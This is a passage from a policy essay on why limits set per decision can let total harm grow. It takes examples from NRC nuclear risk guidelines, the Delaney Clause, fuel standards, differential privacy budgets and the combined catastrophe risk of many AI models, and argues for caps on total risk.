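Operators often want to change their plants or procedures, for example by testing a pump less often. Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC issued in 1998 and revised in 2018, explains how they can use risk estimates to argue for a change to their licence. The guide's limits on core damage are based on both the risk the change would add and the plant's total risk.

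| Added core damage frequency, per million reactor-years | Plant's total, per million reactor-years | NRC's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Any, unless it seems to be well above 100 | Considers the change |
| 1 to 10 | Below 100 | Considers the change |
| 1 to 10 | Above 100 | Does not normally consider it |
| More than 10 | Any | Does not normally consider it |

If the total seems to be well above 100, the NRC expects the operator to look for ways to reduce risk rather than add to it. The limits for a large early release work the same way but are ten times stricter. The guide treats all these boundaries as approximate.

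This combines a limit on marginal risk with a check on absolute risk. Without the check, a plant could keep adding small risks forever, and without the limit, a very safe plant could add a great deal of risk at once. The guide also says operators should track the cumulative effect of their changes and the NRC should consider it.

### One plant, five changes

Suppose a plant has an estimated core damage frequency of 85 per million reactor-years, and its operator requests five changes over several years.

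| Change | Added risk | New total | Within the guidelines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a pump less often | 0.9 | 85.9 | Yes |
| Allow more time to repair a backup generator | 4 | 89.9 | Yes |
| Inspect some pipes less often | 0.9 | 90.8 | Yes |
| Allow more time to repair a cooling pump | 6 | 96.8 | Yes |
| Extend the generator repair time again | 5 | 101.8 | No, because the total exceeds 100 |

The first four changes add a total of 11.8. If the operator had requested them as one change, the NRC would not normally have considered it, because the limit for a single change is 10. Splitting the request avoids that limit, much as an AI developer could release an intermediate model to stay within a per-release limit. At the nuclear plant, however, the ceiling of 100 stops the fifth change, and a reviewer who looks at the cumulative record can object earlier.

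The check is weaker for very small changes. An operator could make 20 changes that each add 0.9, for a total of 18, and none would be large enough to trigger the requirement that the plant's total be below 100. The only safeguard is the duty to track cumulative effects, and the guide sets no maximum for their sum, so the NRC has to use its judgement.

An improvement to the plant can also allow new risks. If the operator installs another emergency pump that reduces core damage frequency by 15, the total falls from 96.8 to 81.8 and the rejected fifth change passes. The plant ends up at 86.8, slightly above where it started, because the looser rules add more risk than the pump removes. The ceiling of 100 still limits such trades. The guide also calls for operators to use risk analysis to find ways of reducing risk, not just to remove requirements they dislike.

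### Giving up old margins

A more accurate calculation can lower a plant's estimated risk, just as a new pump can. If analysts had assumed that a fire in one room would destroy everything in it, and a detailed study shows that half the equipment would survive, the estimate falls even though the plant has not changed. The operator can then request changes that the old estimate would have ruled out.

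The NRC has twice let operators test reactor containments for leaks less often. A containment is the thick, airtight building meant to hold radioactive material in after an accident. American operators used to test the whole building three times every ten years by pumping it full of air. In a 1995 study, the NRC found that testing once in 20 years would raise the risk imperceptibly, mainly because separate tests of individual valves and seals already find most leaks. That year it changed its rules to allow a test every ten years for buildings with a good record. Operators later used Regulatory Guide 1.174 to argue for a test every 15 years, and the NRC agreed.

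The change was probably sensible, since the tests were expensive and prolonged plant shutdowns. But the old schedule also protected against possible errors in the study, such as overlooking a kind of corrosion. With 15 years between tests, a leak that only the full test can detect could go unnoticed for much longer.

Operators have also used more precise measurement to reduce safety margins. The NRC used to require them to analyse certain accidents as if the reactor were running at 102% of its licensed power, to allow for a 2% instrument error. More accurate flow meters then reduced the possible error, and in 2000 the NRC let operators allow for the actual error instead. Under the old rule, the operator of a reactor licensed for 3,000 megawatts of heat had to analyse these accidents at 3,060 megawatts. With a meter accurate to 0.4%, the reactor can routinely run at about 3,048 megawatts,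 which is closer to the 3,060 in the old analysis but does not exceed it even after allowing for the meter's error.

Regulatory Guide 1.174 partly guards against relying too much on calculations. Whatever the estimated risk, a change must keep enough safety margin and preserve defence in depth, meaning several independent barriers so that no single failure causes a disaster. The operator must also monitor the results. These conditions would stop an operator from removing the containment building on the grounds that the core was very unlikely to melt. But they are much less precise than the numerical criteria, and a reviewer may find it hard to say how much margin is enough when the calculated risk is tiny.

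### Per reactor or per site

The NRC's core damage guideline of 1 in 10,000 a year applies to each reactor separately. People who live near a site with six reactors that each just meet it are exposed to a combined core damage frequency of about 6 in 10,000 a year.

Adding up the frequencies still misses part of the problem, because one event can damage several reactors. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. A separate estimate for each reactor would not show how much harder it is for staff to control three accidents at once, or how much more radioactive material can escape.

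A limit for the whole site would deal with both problems if analysts modelled the shared causes properly. It would also make it harder to add a reactor to an existing site, even though such a site already has trained staff and emergency plans. The same reactor would pass more easily on an empty site but add about as much to the total national risk. Guidance for advanced reactors that the NRC endorsed in 2020 moves partway towards a site limit by stating risk per plant-year, since a plant can include several reactors.

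Neither kind of goal limits the number of reactors in the country. If the number tripled, the method behind ESARR 4 would require each reactor to be three times safer, but the NRC's guideline would stay the same.

That difference matters more if reactors become small and numerous. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with proposals due in nine months and final rules in 18. The order called for a process to license microreactors and modular reactors in high volume. A thousand microreactors that each just met the 1 in 10,000 guideline would damage a core about once every ten years. Each accident would involve far less fuel than one at a large plant, so the harm might still be smaller, but regulators couldn't determine that from the frequency alone.

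The order set no new limit on core damage, but it told the NRC to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer. If the NRC dropped that assumption, analysts would expect fewer cancers from the same release of radioactive material. A plant could then have larger or more frequent releases and still meet the 1986 cancer goal, without any change to the goal's wording.

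### Who keeps the count

Both systems depend on knowing how much activity there is. European air traffic has unusually good exposure records because EUROCONTROL's central flow unit has data on the flights that controllers handle. The United States has fewer than 100 commercial power reactors, all at publicly known sites and run by at most a few dozen companies.

Reporting is harder. EUROCONTROL set up its Safety Regulation Commission in 1998, according to ICAO, and national authorities have sent it yearly summaries of accidents and incidents. But when EUROCONTROL's staff wanted reliable figures on less serious incidents for the 2008 draft, they judged that only 12 of 29 countries reported well enough. Even among those 12, the number of "major" incidents in a year ranged from 0 to 433. Some of that range reflects how much traffic each country has. Countries also classified similar events differently;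 Europe had a common target and common forms, but a separate regulator in each country decided what to write on them.

American nuclear operators have one main regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and a strong interest in one another's safety, because a serious accident at any plant could shut down the rest. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates lessons from mistakes at each one. The NRC runs a programme that estimates how close each serious incident came to damaging a core. It can add up those estimates to look for a change in risk across all the plants without waiting for another meltdown.

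A second order that President Trump signed in May 2025 moved some new reactors out of this arrangement. Under a pilot programme, the Department of Energy, rather than the NRC, authorises test reactors built outside the national laboratories. The programme aims to start up at least three by 4 July 2026. A few small test reactors add little to the national total risk, but calculating that total now requires records from both agencies.

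## What the cases share, and how a limit on total harm would work

European air traffic control is unusual because it started from a limit on total harm. In most of the other cases, the person who approves a strike, a model or a device considers only that decision, and nobody is responsible for the total.

| Case | What the rule limits | Unit of decision | Documented loosening | Total harm | Evidence |
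|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American air strikes | Expected civilian casualties | Each strike | Officials revised the limit | Disputed | Strong on revisions, weak on better bombs |
| Strikes in Gaza | Expected civilian deaths | Each strike | Officials raised the limit, and more strikes passed | Far higher than in earlier wars | Strong that both happened, weak on each one's share |
| AI safety policies | Capability and residual risk | Each model | Developers revised the limits | Not measured | Strong on wording, weak on harm |
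| Comparison with rival AI models | Risk added to a baseline | Each release | None yet, though the baseline can move | Not measured | Weak, mostly prediction |
| Medical AI | Performance against an older device | Each device | Officials revised the rules | Unknown | Strong on the rules, weak on harm |
| Driverless cars | Quality of driving, usually without a figure | Each company or type of car | More use | Probably fewer injuries overall | Fairly strong for Waymo |
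| European air traffic | Accidents a year, written as a rate | The whole system | None | No clear rise | Weak, because accidents are so rare |
| American nuclear plants | Added and total risk of core damage | Each change to a reactor | Finer estimates removed margins | Only estimated | Strong on margins, weak on harm |

### Limits that people raised and limits that stayed fixed

In the first three cases and in medical AI, the best-documented cause of loosening is a decision to change the rule. Technology was improving in all four, but the people in charge could have made the same changes without better technology.

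Limits that stayed the same while more activity passed them are harder to find. In the clearest example, Waymo's mileage and crashes both grew with no new crash standard, but human drivers would probably have crashed more over the same distance. Operators of American nuclear plants used existing risk guidelines to test containments less often. In Gaza, the limit rose while software was producing more targets, so the effect of the software alone is unknown.

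So, after accounting for substitution, none of the cases shows that a fixed limit by itself raised total harm. A limit on total harm can stop growth that happens without anyone deciding to accept more harm, but it can't bind an authority that wants a looser rule. The IDF, for example, reportedly removed its daily limit.

### The Delaney Clause, a zero limit that became stricter

The Delaney Clause, which the US Congress added to food law in 1958, had the opposite problem. It forbids the FDA to find a food additive safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. In 1962 Congress made an exception for drugs in animal feed, provided that government-approved tests find no residue in the meat, milk or eggs.

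Under that exception, better instruments make the rule stricter. A billion kilograms of meat could contain almost a kilogram of the drug and still pass a test that detects one part per billion, but it would have to contain less than a gram to pass one that detects one part per trillion. Chemists can now detect one part per trillion fairly easily, and the Center for Research on Ingredient Safety at Michigan State University is nearly certain that lawmakers in 1958 did not have such sensitivity in mind.

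Congress knew in 1962 that tests would improve. Representative Leonor Sullivan, who opposed the exception, reminded her colleagues that the government had recently spent $10 million taking hormone-treated chickens off the market. Officials had considered the drug safe until they learned of residues in the chickens' skin.

But the rule did not tighten automatically. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), a Justice Department opinion, concluded that the FDA could keep using an approved test after a more sensitive one appeared, which let officials slow the tightening. If the approved test did find a residue, however, the agency could not dismiss it as too small to matter.

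For additives that fall outside the exception, the clause can also tighten when toxicologists learn more. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food and swallowed drugs. Coneski and Rainer note in *Does the Delaney Clause Interfere With FDA's Science-Based Decision-Making?* (2025) that the agency also said clearly that the evidence did not show a risk to human health from the permitted uses. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Red Dye No. 3 and the Delaney Clause* (2025) objects that the clause prevents the FDA from judging whether the data show a "reasonable certainty of harm".

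A limit that tightens regardless of the size of the harm is hard to keep. Two federal appeals courts refused to read an exception for trivial risks into the clause, so only Congress could relax it. In 1996 Congress did so for pesticide residues in processed food, replacing the zero-risk standard with "a reasonable certainty of no harm", according to the trade magazine Packaging World.

### Capping the total in the 1,000-use example

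A limit on total harm lets more uses pass as technology improves, but fewer than a fixed limit per use does. The earlier example had 1,000 possible uses, with expected harm spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a limit of 10 per use. Suppose the rule instead caps total harm at 500 and admits the least harmful uses first.

| Harm per use, relative to the original | Uses allowed by a limit of 10 per use | Their total harm | Uses allowed by a total cap of 500 | Highest harm of a use under the cap |
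|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 200 | 1,000 | 141 | 7.1 |
| 1/10 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 316 | 3.2 |
| 1/20 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 447 | 2.2 |
| 1/100 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 1 |

Let *e* again be the harm of a use relative to the original system. There are then 10/*e* uses per unit of harm. Admitting every use with a harm up to *y* allows 10*y*/*e* uses with an average harm of *y*/2, so

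total harm = 5y² / e

Setting the total to 500 gives *y* = 10√*e* and allows 100/√*e* uses. A hundredfold improvement therefore allows ten times as many uses, which is all 1,000. Beyond that point the cap has no effect, because total harm is below 500 even without restrictions.

This result depends on somebody ranking all the proposals before any go ahead. If the authority instead approves them in the order they arrive, the average use at a tenth of the original harm does 5 units, so the cap is used up after about 100 uses, no more than with the original technology. How the authority chooses uses can matter as much as the size of the cap.

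### Emission rates and emission caps

Economists have studied a similar problem in pollution control. A low carbon fuel standard limits the average carbon emitted per unit of energy, but not total emissions. In *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?*, Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) showed that such a standard can raise total emissions. The standard acts as a tax on fuels dirtier than it requires and a subsidy for cleaner ones. Producers can meet it by selling less dirty fuel or more clean fuel, and usually find it best to do both.

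For example, suppose petrol emits 10 units of carbon per unit of energy and ethanol emits 6. A company sells 90 units of petrol and 10 of ethanol, emitting 960 units of carbon at an average of 9.6. A new standard requires an average of 9. If the company keeps selling 90 units of petrol and raises ethanol sales to 30, its average falls to 9 but its total emissions rise to 1,080. If it instead cuts petrol to 75 and raises ethanol to 25, it also meets the standard, and its total emissions fall to 900.

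In practice, the second kind of response seems more likely. Holland and his co-authors simulated a national standard using figures typical of American fuel markets and found that it was unlikely to raise emissions. With one set of figures, cutting carbon per unit of energy by 10% reduced total emissions by 45%. But a 10% cut in the rate cost $307 to $2,272 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, while a cost-effective policy could achieve the same total reduction for $60 to $868.

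Holland and colleagues argue that their analysis applies to any policy that regulates a rate when the real target is a total. They cite school-leaving exams in South Africa, where the pass rate rose after 1997 but the number of passes fell slightly. This may be because schools under pressure to raise their pass rates entered fewer weak students.

They also show that dividing by a fixed historical quantity, instead of the current one, turns a rate into a cap. If the company in the example may emit 9 units of carbon for each of the 100 units of energy it used to sell, it may emit 900 in total, however much it sells now. Dividing by the number of dangerous requests in some past month would likewise turn an AI developer's failure rate of 1 in 20 into a fixed number of dangerous answers.

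A fixed cap can fail when demand rises suddenly. RECLAIM, southern California's market for pollution permits, nearly collapsed during the state's electricity crisis because critics blamed its rigid limits for contributing to high power prices. A rate-based limit allows more emissions in a year of high demand, which is part of its political appeal.

### How privacy budgets limit a total

Organisations that publish statistics about people already use a form of limit on total harm. In differential privacy, an organisation adds random noise to its results so that nobody can learn much about any one person from them. A number called ε (epsilon) measures the most anyone could learn. Including one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.72. That factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and nearly 9 million when ε is 16.

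These losses add up. If one release has a loss of ε₁ and another ε₂, their combined loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂, as the US standards institute NIST explains in its training slides. A privacy budget limits this sum. Once an organisation has used up the budget, it must stop answering questions about those data.

Apple's early system shows how a budget can fail to limit the total. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, took the software apart to find its settings, which Apple had not published. Each item that a user's computer sent to Apple, such as an emoji or a new word, had a loss of 1 or 2, within the range researchers typically use. But the system allowed several items a day:

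| Type of data | Loss per item | Items a day | Loss a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | | | 16 |

Macs did not seem to collect links into apps yet, so their actual maximum was 6 a day. Apple renewed the budget every day and let unused amounts carry over. If someone used no emoji for 20 days, their device could send 20 over the next two days. Apple set no lifetime limit, so at 16 a day, the permitted loss after a year was 5,840.

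Tang and colleagues praised Apple for using differential privacy, but argued it should publish its settings, let users choose them, and set sensible limits for each day and for the lifetime of a device. They also found Apple was loosening its limits. A minor update doubled the daily allowance for new words, and a test version of the next iPhone software permitted at least 29 more units of privacy loss a day. Apple didn't attach users' identities to the reports, so the practical risk may have been smaller than the sum suggests. These findings are from 2017, and Apple may have changed its settings since.

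A newer project shows why one budget should cover everyone who draws on the same data. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, is drafting a way for browsers to measure whether advertisements lead to purchases without tracking people across sites. At first, the main limit was a separate privacy budget for each advertiser. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proved that an advertiser could learn more about a person than its own budget allowed, even if no advertisers colluded. One advertiser's results can influence which advertisements people see next, so the data another advertiser measures can contain information about those results. In the worst case, the excess grows in proportion to the number of advertisers.

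They recommended one budget for all advertisers together, but an attacker can use up a shared budget. In their example, each advertiser may use 0.5 and all of them together may use 4, so an attacker who registers eight web domains could use up a person's whole budget in a single visit, leaving nothing for honest advertisers. Tholoniat and colleagues therefore added quotas for the sites that show advertisements and the sites where people buy things, and limited how many new domains can draw on the budget each time a user clicks. The W3C draft now includes this design.

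### What a limit on total harm must specify

Anyone designing a limit on total harm has to answer six questions. The browser design includes an answer to each, and the last column suggests how a government might answer them for the misuse of AI models.

| Question | Browser privacy budget | Possible limit on AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count? | Privacy loss from measuring advertisements | Dangerous answers, or serious incidents traced to a model |
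| Over what period? | A fixed period of a person's browsing, such as a week | A year |
| Who is covered? | Every web domain that requests a report | Every developer, including those that publish model weights |
| How is the total divided? | Quotas for sites and for each user action | Shares that a regulator assigns or auctions |
| Who keeps the records? | The user's browser | Developers, with outside checks on samples of conversations |
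| What happens when it runs out? | The browser sends an empty report | Developers restrict access or strengthen filters until the next year |

The browser's budget applies separately to each period, so a person's total loss over many years has no limit. Apple's system had the same weakness. Empty reports also cause advertisers to undercount their sales. For AI models that people run on their own computers, nobody can count the dangerous answers, so the limit would have to be based on incidents or estimates.

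Privacy loss is also easier to budget than most harms, because the browser can calculate an upper bound on the loss before it sends a report, and these bounds provably add up to a bound on the total. An officer planning an air strike has only an estimate, which may be badly wrong. If a commander had a budget of 500 deaths and the estimates were half the true figure, the commander would appear to be within budget after 1,000 deaths. A limit on total harm therefore needs regular checks against what actually happened, with the remaining budget recalculated from the corrected figures.

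### Twenty AI models with a 1% risk each

Suppose each of 20 AI models has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A developer might consider a 1% risk acceptable for its own model, and a regulator that looked at one model at a time might agree. Far fewer people would accept the 18% overall risk from 20 such models. To keep the overall risk at 1%, each of the 20 models would need a risk of about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. With 40 models, each would need a risk of about 1 in 4,000. The permitted risk per model has to fall as the number of models grows, much as the permitted accident rate falls as traffic increases under the European air traffic method.

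The risks may not be independent. If all 20 developers rely on the same safety technique and every catastrophe would come from its failure, the models fail together and the overall chance is 1%. If no two models could ever fail together, it is 20%. Otherwise it is somewhere in between, as long as each model's total risk stays at 1%. For instance, if each model has a 0.5% risk of its own and a 0.5% risk from a flaw they all share, the overall chance is about 10%. Shared flaws make a catastrophe less likely but potentially worse, since several models would fail at once.

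Models can also make one another more dangerous, for example if a criminal uses one to break the safeguards on another. Each model's risk would then be more than 1%, and testing each model alone would not reveal the increase.

No single developer controls the total risk. If one of the 20 withdraws its model, it bears the whole loss from withdrawing, but the overall chance falls only from 18.2% to 17.4%. It also can't see the results of the others' internal tests or require them to stop. A limit on the total would therefore have to come from a government or an agreement among developers, and a national government could bind only the developers it has power over.

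Even a government could not check the 1-in-2,000 figure, because nobody can reliably estimate a single model's chance of causing a catastrophe. A cap is more practical for harms frequent enough to count, such as dangerous answers or successful cyberattacks. For catastrophes, regulators could still use a stated total to work out how much stricter they should become as the number of models grows.

### Overall risk in current research and the EU code

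Researchers have done little work on how to judge overall risk from AI, even for one model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls the subject "underdeveloped" and explains that risks are difficult to add up because they involve different kinds of harm: a cyberattack costs money, a biological weapon kills people, and manipulation erodes trust. Older industries sometimes use weighted sums, or accept a new risk if they reduce another by at least as much. It is unclear whether either method suits AI, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

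*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, notes that the EU's AI Act, California's law and the commitments companies made in Seoul all call for assessments of systemic risk but mostly leave the methods undefined. According to the paper, established methods from other industries are of limited use for frontier AI.

One recent proposal, *CENTRY* (2026), does use a budget. It divides the total risk allowed for an AI system among the system's data, hardware and models, and continually updates an estimate of how much of the budget each has used. This could help a company find the riskiest part of its system. But the budget covers only one system, so a company with ten systems could have ten budgets.

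The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also has developers assess risk one model at a time. Under Commitment 4, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers who sign must set criteria for accepting systemic risk and decide whether the risks "stemming from the model are acceptable". They choose the acceptable level themselves, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They must choose it in advance, so that they can't adjust it when a release is due, and should release the model only if all its systemic risks are acceptable.

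The code also requires a safety margin to allow for errors in testing, safeguards that users get around, and abilities that a model gains after its assessment. This margin could keep one model's risk well below the limit, but it wouldn't prevent the 20-model problem, because it covers uncertainty about one model and doesn't need to grow when other companies release theirs.

The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally agreed that not every threshold should apply to a model. They also agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that governments should be able to enforce them, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. Those views fit a limit on total risk fairly well, though the survey's published summary reports no support for such a limit specifically.

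### Objections to capping the total

A cap on total harm can block uses that do more good than harm. Suppose each use in the example prevents 8 units of harm elsewhere, and improvements have cut the harm from each use to a tenth of its original level. Of the 1,000 possible uses, 800 then do more good than harm. The cap of 500 units allows only 316 uses, for a net benefit of about 2,030 units. The fixed limit of 10 units per use allows all 1,000, for a higher net benefit of 3,000 units, even though the uses cause ten times as much total harm as under the cap.

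If each use prevents only 3 units of harm, the cap does better than the fixed limit. The cap produces a net gain of about 450, which is almost the best possible, while the fixed limit produces a net loss of 2,000. A cap on harm alone is therefore more suitable where the benefits are small, doubtful or go to people other than those harmed. It is a poor rule for diabetic eye screening or driverless cars, where the limit also has to count the harm prevented.

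People may also come to treat a cap as an allowance. An organisation that has used only 300 of its 500 units by November has little reason to avoid using another 200, and may want to use them so that nobody lowers next year's cap. Setting the cap too high has a similar effect. A separate duty to take precautions can help, as in the law of war. Governments can also stop unused amounts from carrying over, as Apple did with its limit.

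Counting uses against the cap in order of arrival favours early movers. If the first five AI developers use up the whole permitted risk, a sixth with a safer model must wait. Established companies would also have good reason to support such a rule. An auction would let the sixth developer buy a share, and it would pay less because its safer model needs a smaller one. But auctions favour rich companies, and a company might buy shares just to keep rivals out, as the attacker does with a browser's privacy budget. Limiting how much one company can hold would reduce that danger.

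A limit on total harm also doesn't control who suffers it. A cap of 500 units across 100 villages allows an average of 5 each, but it also allows all 500 to fall on one village. A second limit of 20 units per village would prevent this and still leave the authority considerable freedom. Some existing rules similarly protect particular groups. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk thresholds for people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

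### Alternatives to a cap

Other rules could restrain total harm as systems improve. The table shows how several of them would apply to the same example once each use does a tenth of its original harm.

| Rule | Uses allowed | Total harm | Highest harm of one use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 10 per use | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Limit per use that falls in step with the technology, to 1 | 100 | 50 | 1 |
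| Limit per use that falls 10% a year for ten years, to 3.5 | 349 | 608 | 3.5 |
| Limit of 10 per use, with precautions that halve all harm | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5 |
| Total cap of 500, least harmful uses first | 316 | 500 | 3.2 |
| Total cap of 500, in order of arrival | About 100 | About 500 | Up to 10 |

A limit per use that tightens on a schedule has nearly the same effect as the cap and needs no running count of harm. California planned its fuel standard this way, with the permitted carbon per unit of energy declining over time. But someone must forecast how fast the technology will improve. In the table, the technology takes ten years to reach a tenth of its original harm. If it took only three, the limit would have fallen only to 7.3 by then, and total harm would be about 2,660. A schedule set years in advance would suit AI poorly because AI progress is fast and hard to predict.

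Lowering the limit in step with the technology is simpler but probably too strict. It always allows the same 100 uses, so the public would get safer versions of them but no new ones, and developers couldn't add uses by making their systems safer.

British regulators use the term ALARP for a duty to reduce risk as far as practicable. This duty requires no forecast, but it doesn't limit the number of uses. In the table it halves total harm to 2,500, which is still five times the original figure.

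Combining limits usually works better than relying on one, though it requires more record-keeping. A limit per decision stops any single use from doing too much harm, and people can apply it without knowing what everyone else is doing. A limit on the total then restricts growth in total harm that the first limit misses. American nuclear regulators combine the two for each plant, and the browser design checks several limits before it sends any report.

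A government could introduce such a combination for AI in stages. It could first require developers to report use and serious incidents in the same format, so that somebody can add them up. It could then set a total at which it would review the limits for individual models. A review would be less automatic than a cap, because officials might change nothing, but it would not shut down a useful service because of a bad estimate. Strategic proportionality would work similarly in war, since leaders would have to reconsider their rules for single attacks as civilian deaths mounted.
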